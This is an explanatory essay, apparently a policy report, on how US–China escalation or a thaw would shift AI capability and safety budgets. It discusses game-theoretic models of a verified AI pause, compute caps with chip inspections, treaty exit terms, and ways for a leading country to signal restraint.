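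Suppose the companies would have bought 100 servers in calmer times. The crisis brings government orders and makes them want 110, but only 70 are available. If scarcity raises the price by 40 percent, they will spend 98 percent of what they would have spent in calmer times (70 × 1.4 = 98). Anyone looking only at capital expenditure might conclude that the crisis had changed nothing. If suppliers kept prices steady, spending would fall by 30 percent.

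A milder escalation could also affect supply. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026, China Money Network reported. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium in some semiconductors. China's commerce ministry had also threatened countermeasures over the new American chip rule. But an escalation limited to speeches and sanctions on Chinese companies might raise American AI investment by a few percent, since American factories and data centres could operate as usual.

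In a sharp escalation, government AI budgets would almost certainly rise. US research spending grew by 70 percent in the two years after Sputnik, and the Pentagon already has programmes it could expand. Yet doubling the funding for the Genesis Mission and the drone money in the Senate's bill would add an amount equal to only about 1.5 percent of what the four largest companies spend. Subsidies for chip factories could be bigger, but a new factory takes years to build and would not relieve a shortage that lasted months. If the crisis became a war, the government might shift money from long-term research to ammunition and ships, as it did during the Vietnam War.

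The effect of an escalation on safety work is harder to predict. Governments would pay for protection against cyberattacks and for making military AI reliable, since an unreliable weapon is useless to them. Companies might move computing power from safety research to paying customers or the Pentagon. Falling share prices would hurt the donors who pay for much independent safety work. But a chip shortage would slow capability research and give safety researchers more time before the next generation of models. An escalation could shrink safety budgets and still delay the most dangerous systems, although governments might deploy the models they already had with less testing.

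### Why rivals might keep to a pause

A deep thaw would need an agreement that each side expected the other to keep. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The numbers below are the value of each outcome to a country in Gan's example.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
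|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both countries prefer a shared pause (a payoff of 2.5) to a race (1.0), because a race is more dangerous and costs more. But without inspections they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by advancing whether or not the other pauses, so both race.

Inspections can change the result. If inspectors catch a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own research and the cheat gets only 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when its average payoff is no more than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement:

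p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5, so p ≈ 0.32

Here p is the chance of catching a cheating country in time. Inspectors could therefore deter both countries even if they would catch only about a third of secret programmes, provided governments calculate as the model assumes. A country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Inspectors also have to find the programme early enough for the other country to respond. The follower is six months behind but needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In the model, most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. As the gap closes, there is less to learn, and the follower must rely on its own slower research.

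### Why a pause weakens with time

In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret programme that starts later therefore takes less time to catch up, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Inspectors must search more intensively to have the same one-in-three chance of catching it in time. The table shows the burden that enough monitoring would place on each country, in the same units as the payoffs. Neither country would accept a burden above 1.5, the difference in payoff between a shared pause and a race.

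| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 just before month 19, after which the agreement is no longer worth keeping. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last nearly 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would never start the pause. When a country needs two months to restart its research after a warning, the limit on the pause drops from 19 months to 11.

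The agreement can also require both sides to do the same safety research. That makes the pause safer and more valuable, so the countries will pay for more monitoring, and the limit rises to 25.5 months. Safety spending then helps keep the peace as well as making AI safer.

More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's baseline cost no agreement could begin. Looser chip controls might improve relations enough to start talks, but they might also close the gap in computing power and make the resulting agreement harder to sustain. An American negotiator would therefore have reason to wait until inspections were working before relaxing the controls.

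The idea that time to respond shrinks is more believable than the dates, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. When he replaced the example's mild risks with those from the scenario behind the model, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement held only from month 6 to month 10. It failed earlier because racing is at first so dangerous that neither country believes the other would restart in response to cheating. When he assumed a much safer technology, the agreement was worth so little that it lasted almost no time at baseline cost. Trust and repeated dealings could make an agreement last longer, while false alarms could end it sooner.

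Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan describes, would need a five-year pause, more than three times as long as the one his main example supports. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Slowing the production of new chips would help the agreement last, because growing computing power weakens it. It would also cut capability spending more directly than any other term of the agreement.

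### How limits could work

Barnett describes a system based on an earlier proposal by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. They would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let developers get around the cap. Other countries would inspect all of this. Companies could still run existing models for customers, so most data centres would stay useful.

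Chips are easier to monitor than software. A leading model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and anyone with a copy of the model can copy it again. An inspector can count chips but can't prove that a company has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, so Barnett wants limits that take effect before anyone trains one.

Better methods would weaken the cap over time by reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Estimates of that reduction range from 3 to 60 times a year. At the lowest rate, a model that needed 27,000 chips would need about 1,000 after three years (27,000/3³). Governments would have to keep lowering the cap and inspect ever smaller sites. Countries might also hide chips in military data centres, where they would be reluctant to admit inspectors. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles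 and that experts often misjudge what it can do.

Monitoring equipment may also be unreliable. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could disconnect their chips and let rivals check that the chips had no power. This would be much easier to verify, but the owners would lose the income from running existing models, so they would probably not agree except in an emergency.

An agreement also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. He recommends a fixed period in which a new international organisation would work out what conditions must be met before governments raised the cap. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice, about as long as the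 fastest construction of a leading data centre had taken.

A cap on computing power could reduce spending less if it had a fixed end date. Developers who expected the cap to lapse could use the time to prepare, for example by building data centres for training runs that would start on the first day allowed. Capital expenditure might then barely fall, even though models would improve more slowly. Finke also notes that better data and methods would continue to improve AI under a cap.

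### Showing restraint before there is a treaty

Limits are most useful to a country that fears what its rival will do with AI. If the United States got far ahead, China might fear for its survival and attack before the lead became permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how Washington could convince rivals that it would not use such a lead to destroy or subjugate them. The paper assumes only that a rival might believe AI could give a country this much power.

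Promises alone would do little, because an aggressive government would make them too. Spending money to look peaceful has the same weakness, since a government planning to dominate the world would also pay to avoid being attacked first. With a better signal, a government would lose much more by breaking its word than by keeping it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States place valuable assets in escrow, losing them if it violated the commitment and recovering them if it did not. But the gains from overwhelming power might be worth more than any assets it could put there. A new president could also abandon a predecessor's restraint.

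A government could build restraint into AI by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, which describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. Developers can't yet make models follow these documents reliably, and foreign inspectors would struggle to confirm that nobody had changed them. Special hardware that prevented chips from running certain kinds of AI might be more convincing, but it could take several years to develop.

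Patell and Guest think that restraint becomes more feasible when the rival is unsure whether overwhelming power is possible or whether the United States would use it. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. Several weak signals, including regular talks, could also work better together than alone. These measures would cost very little compared with data centres. Some of the research they require, such as making a model reliably follow its specification, would count as safety spending even if diplomacy failed.

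### What verified limits would do to budgets

Company capability spending would fall in a deep thaw mainly because of the cap, since friendlier feelings have had little visible effect so far. In Gan's model, developers at full speed use half their computing power for capability research. Spending might fall by as much as 40 percent if companies stopped most of that work and bought correspondingly fewer chips, but by 10 percent or less if they used the chips for paying customers instead. The estimate's range is wide because of this uncertainty about customers.

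Government safety funding would grow because inspectors, monitoring equipment and shared research would need money. The Pentagon's part of Nunn-Lugar, at $300 million to $523 million a year, is a rough guide. Adding a similar sum to the $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion that governments now spend on AI safety would make the total about 2.5 to 6 times as large. A serious inspection system might cost far more, because data centres are spread across many countries and their equipment changes every few years.

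Companies would probably spend more on safety as well, since they would need to satisfy inspectors and show that it was safe to raise the cap. But philanthropic spending could fall, because a binding cap could lower the value of donors' AI shares just as the need for independent experts increased. Governments would therefore be unwise to count on donors to pay for verification.

### A thaw, a lead or a rule for companies?

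People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether better relations with China would help. One view is that a thaw would free resources for safety. A 3 percent cut in the four largest companies' capital expenditure would save about $22 billion, at least five times the highest estimate of current global spending on AI safety. Developers who worried less about China could also delay a model to test it more, which may matter more than a larger budget.

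But companies have no duty to put the money they save into safety. The commercial pressure Leike complained about at OpenAI would remain. The argument is much stronger for an agreement that requires safety research than for a general improvement in relations.

Others think a secure American lead would give developers time, because with China far behind they could stop to fix a problem without being overtaken. Amodei has warned that Chinese companies pulling ahead would create "significant national security risk", ABC News reported. Gan's model partly supports the argument. In it, a leader six months ahead can pause alone for 12 months, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. If better security halved the rate at which the leader's ideas spread, it could pause for about 15 months and lower the risk to 18 percent.

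A lead helps safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. Trump has cited America's lead as a reason not to slow down, so extending it might produce more capable AI sooner. The figure of 29 percent also assumes that the danger from the follower ends when the leader finishes. If the follower carries on with its own risky programme, the same pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent. A growing lead might also frighten China and raise the risk of the preventive attack that Patell and Guest want to avoid. Protecting secrets is easier to justify than racing ahead, because it gives a careful government more time without requiring anyone to build more dangerous systems.

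A third group considers diplomacy secondary because companies mainly compete with one another. The evidence on spending and the company race models both favour this view. The US government could reduce the pressure on American developers by setting a common rule for them, without waiting for China.

How strict that rule could be still depends on China. When Gan's model of competing companies includes a foreign follower that keeps racing, the follower overtakes firms under the common rule after about 14 months. To stay ahead until they finished, the firms would need to put at least 0.85 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 0.06 percent. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world would then be 72 percent, compared with 6 percent without a foreign rival. Some rules, such as a monthly limit on risk, could backfire. In the model, this limit slows the leader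 most near the end, so the follower catches up when AI is most powerful, and the worldwide chance of a catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent.

These percentages depend on an extreme scenario, but the connection they illustrate is plausible. Competition between companies explains today's budgets better than rivalry with China does, so a domestic rule would probably do more for safety over the next year than another summit. The longer and stricter the rule, the more its supporters would need China to accept a similar one.
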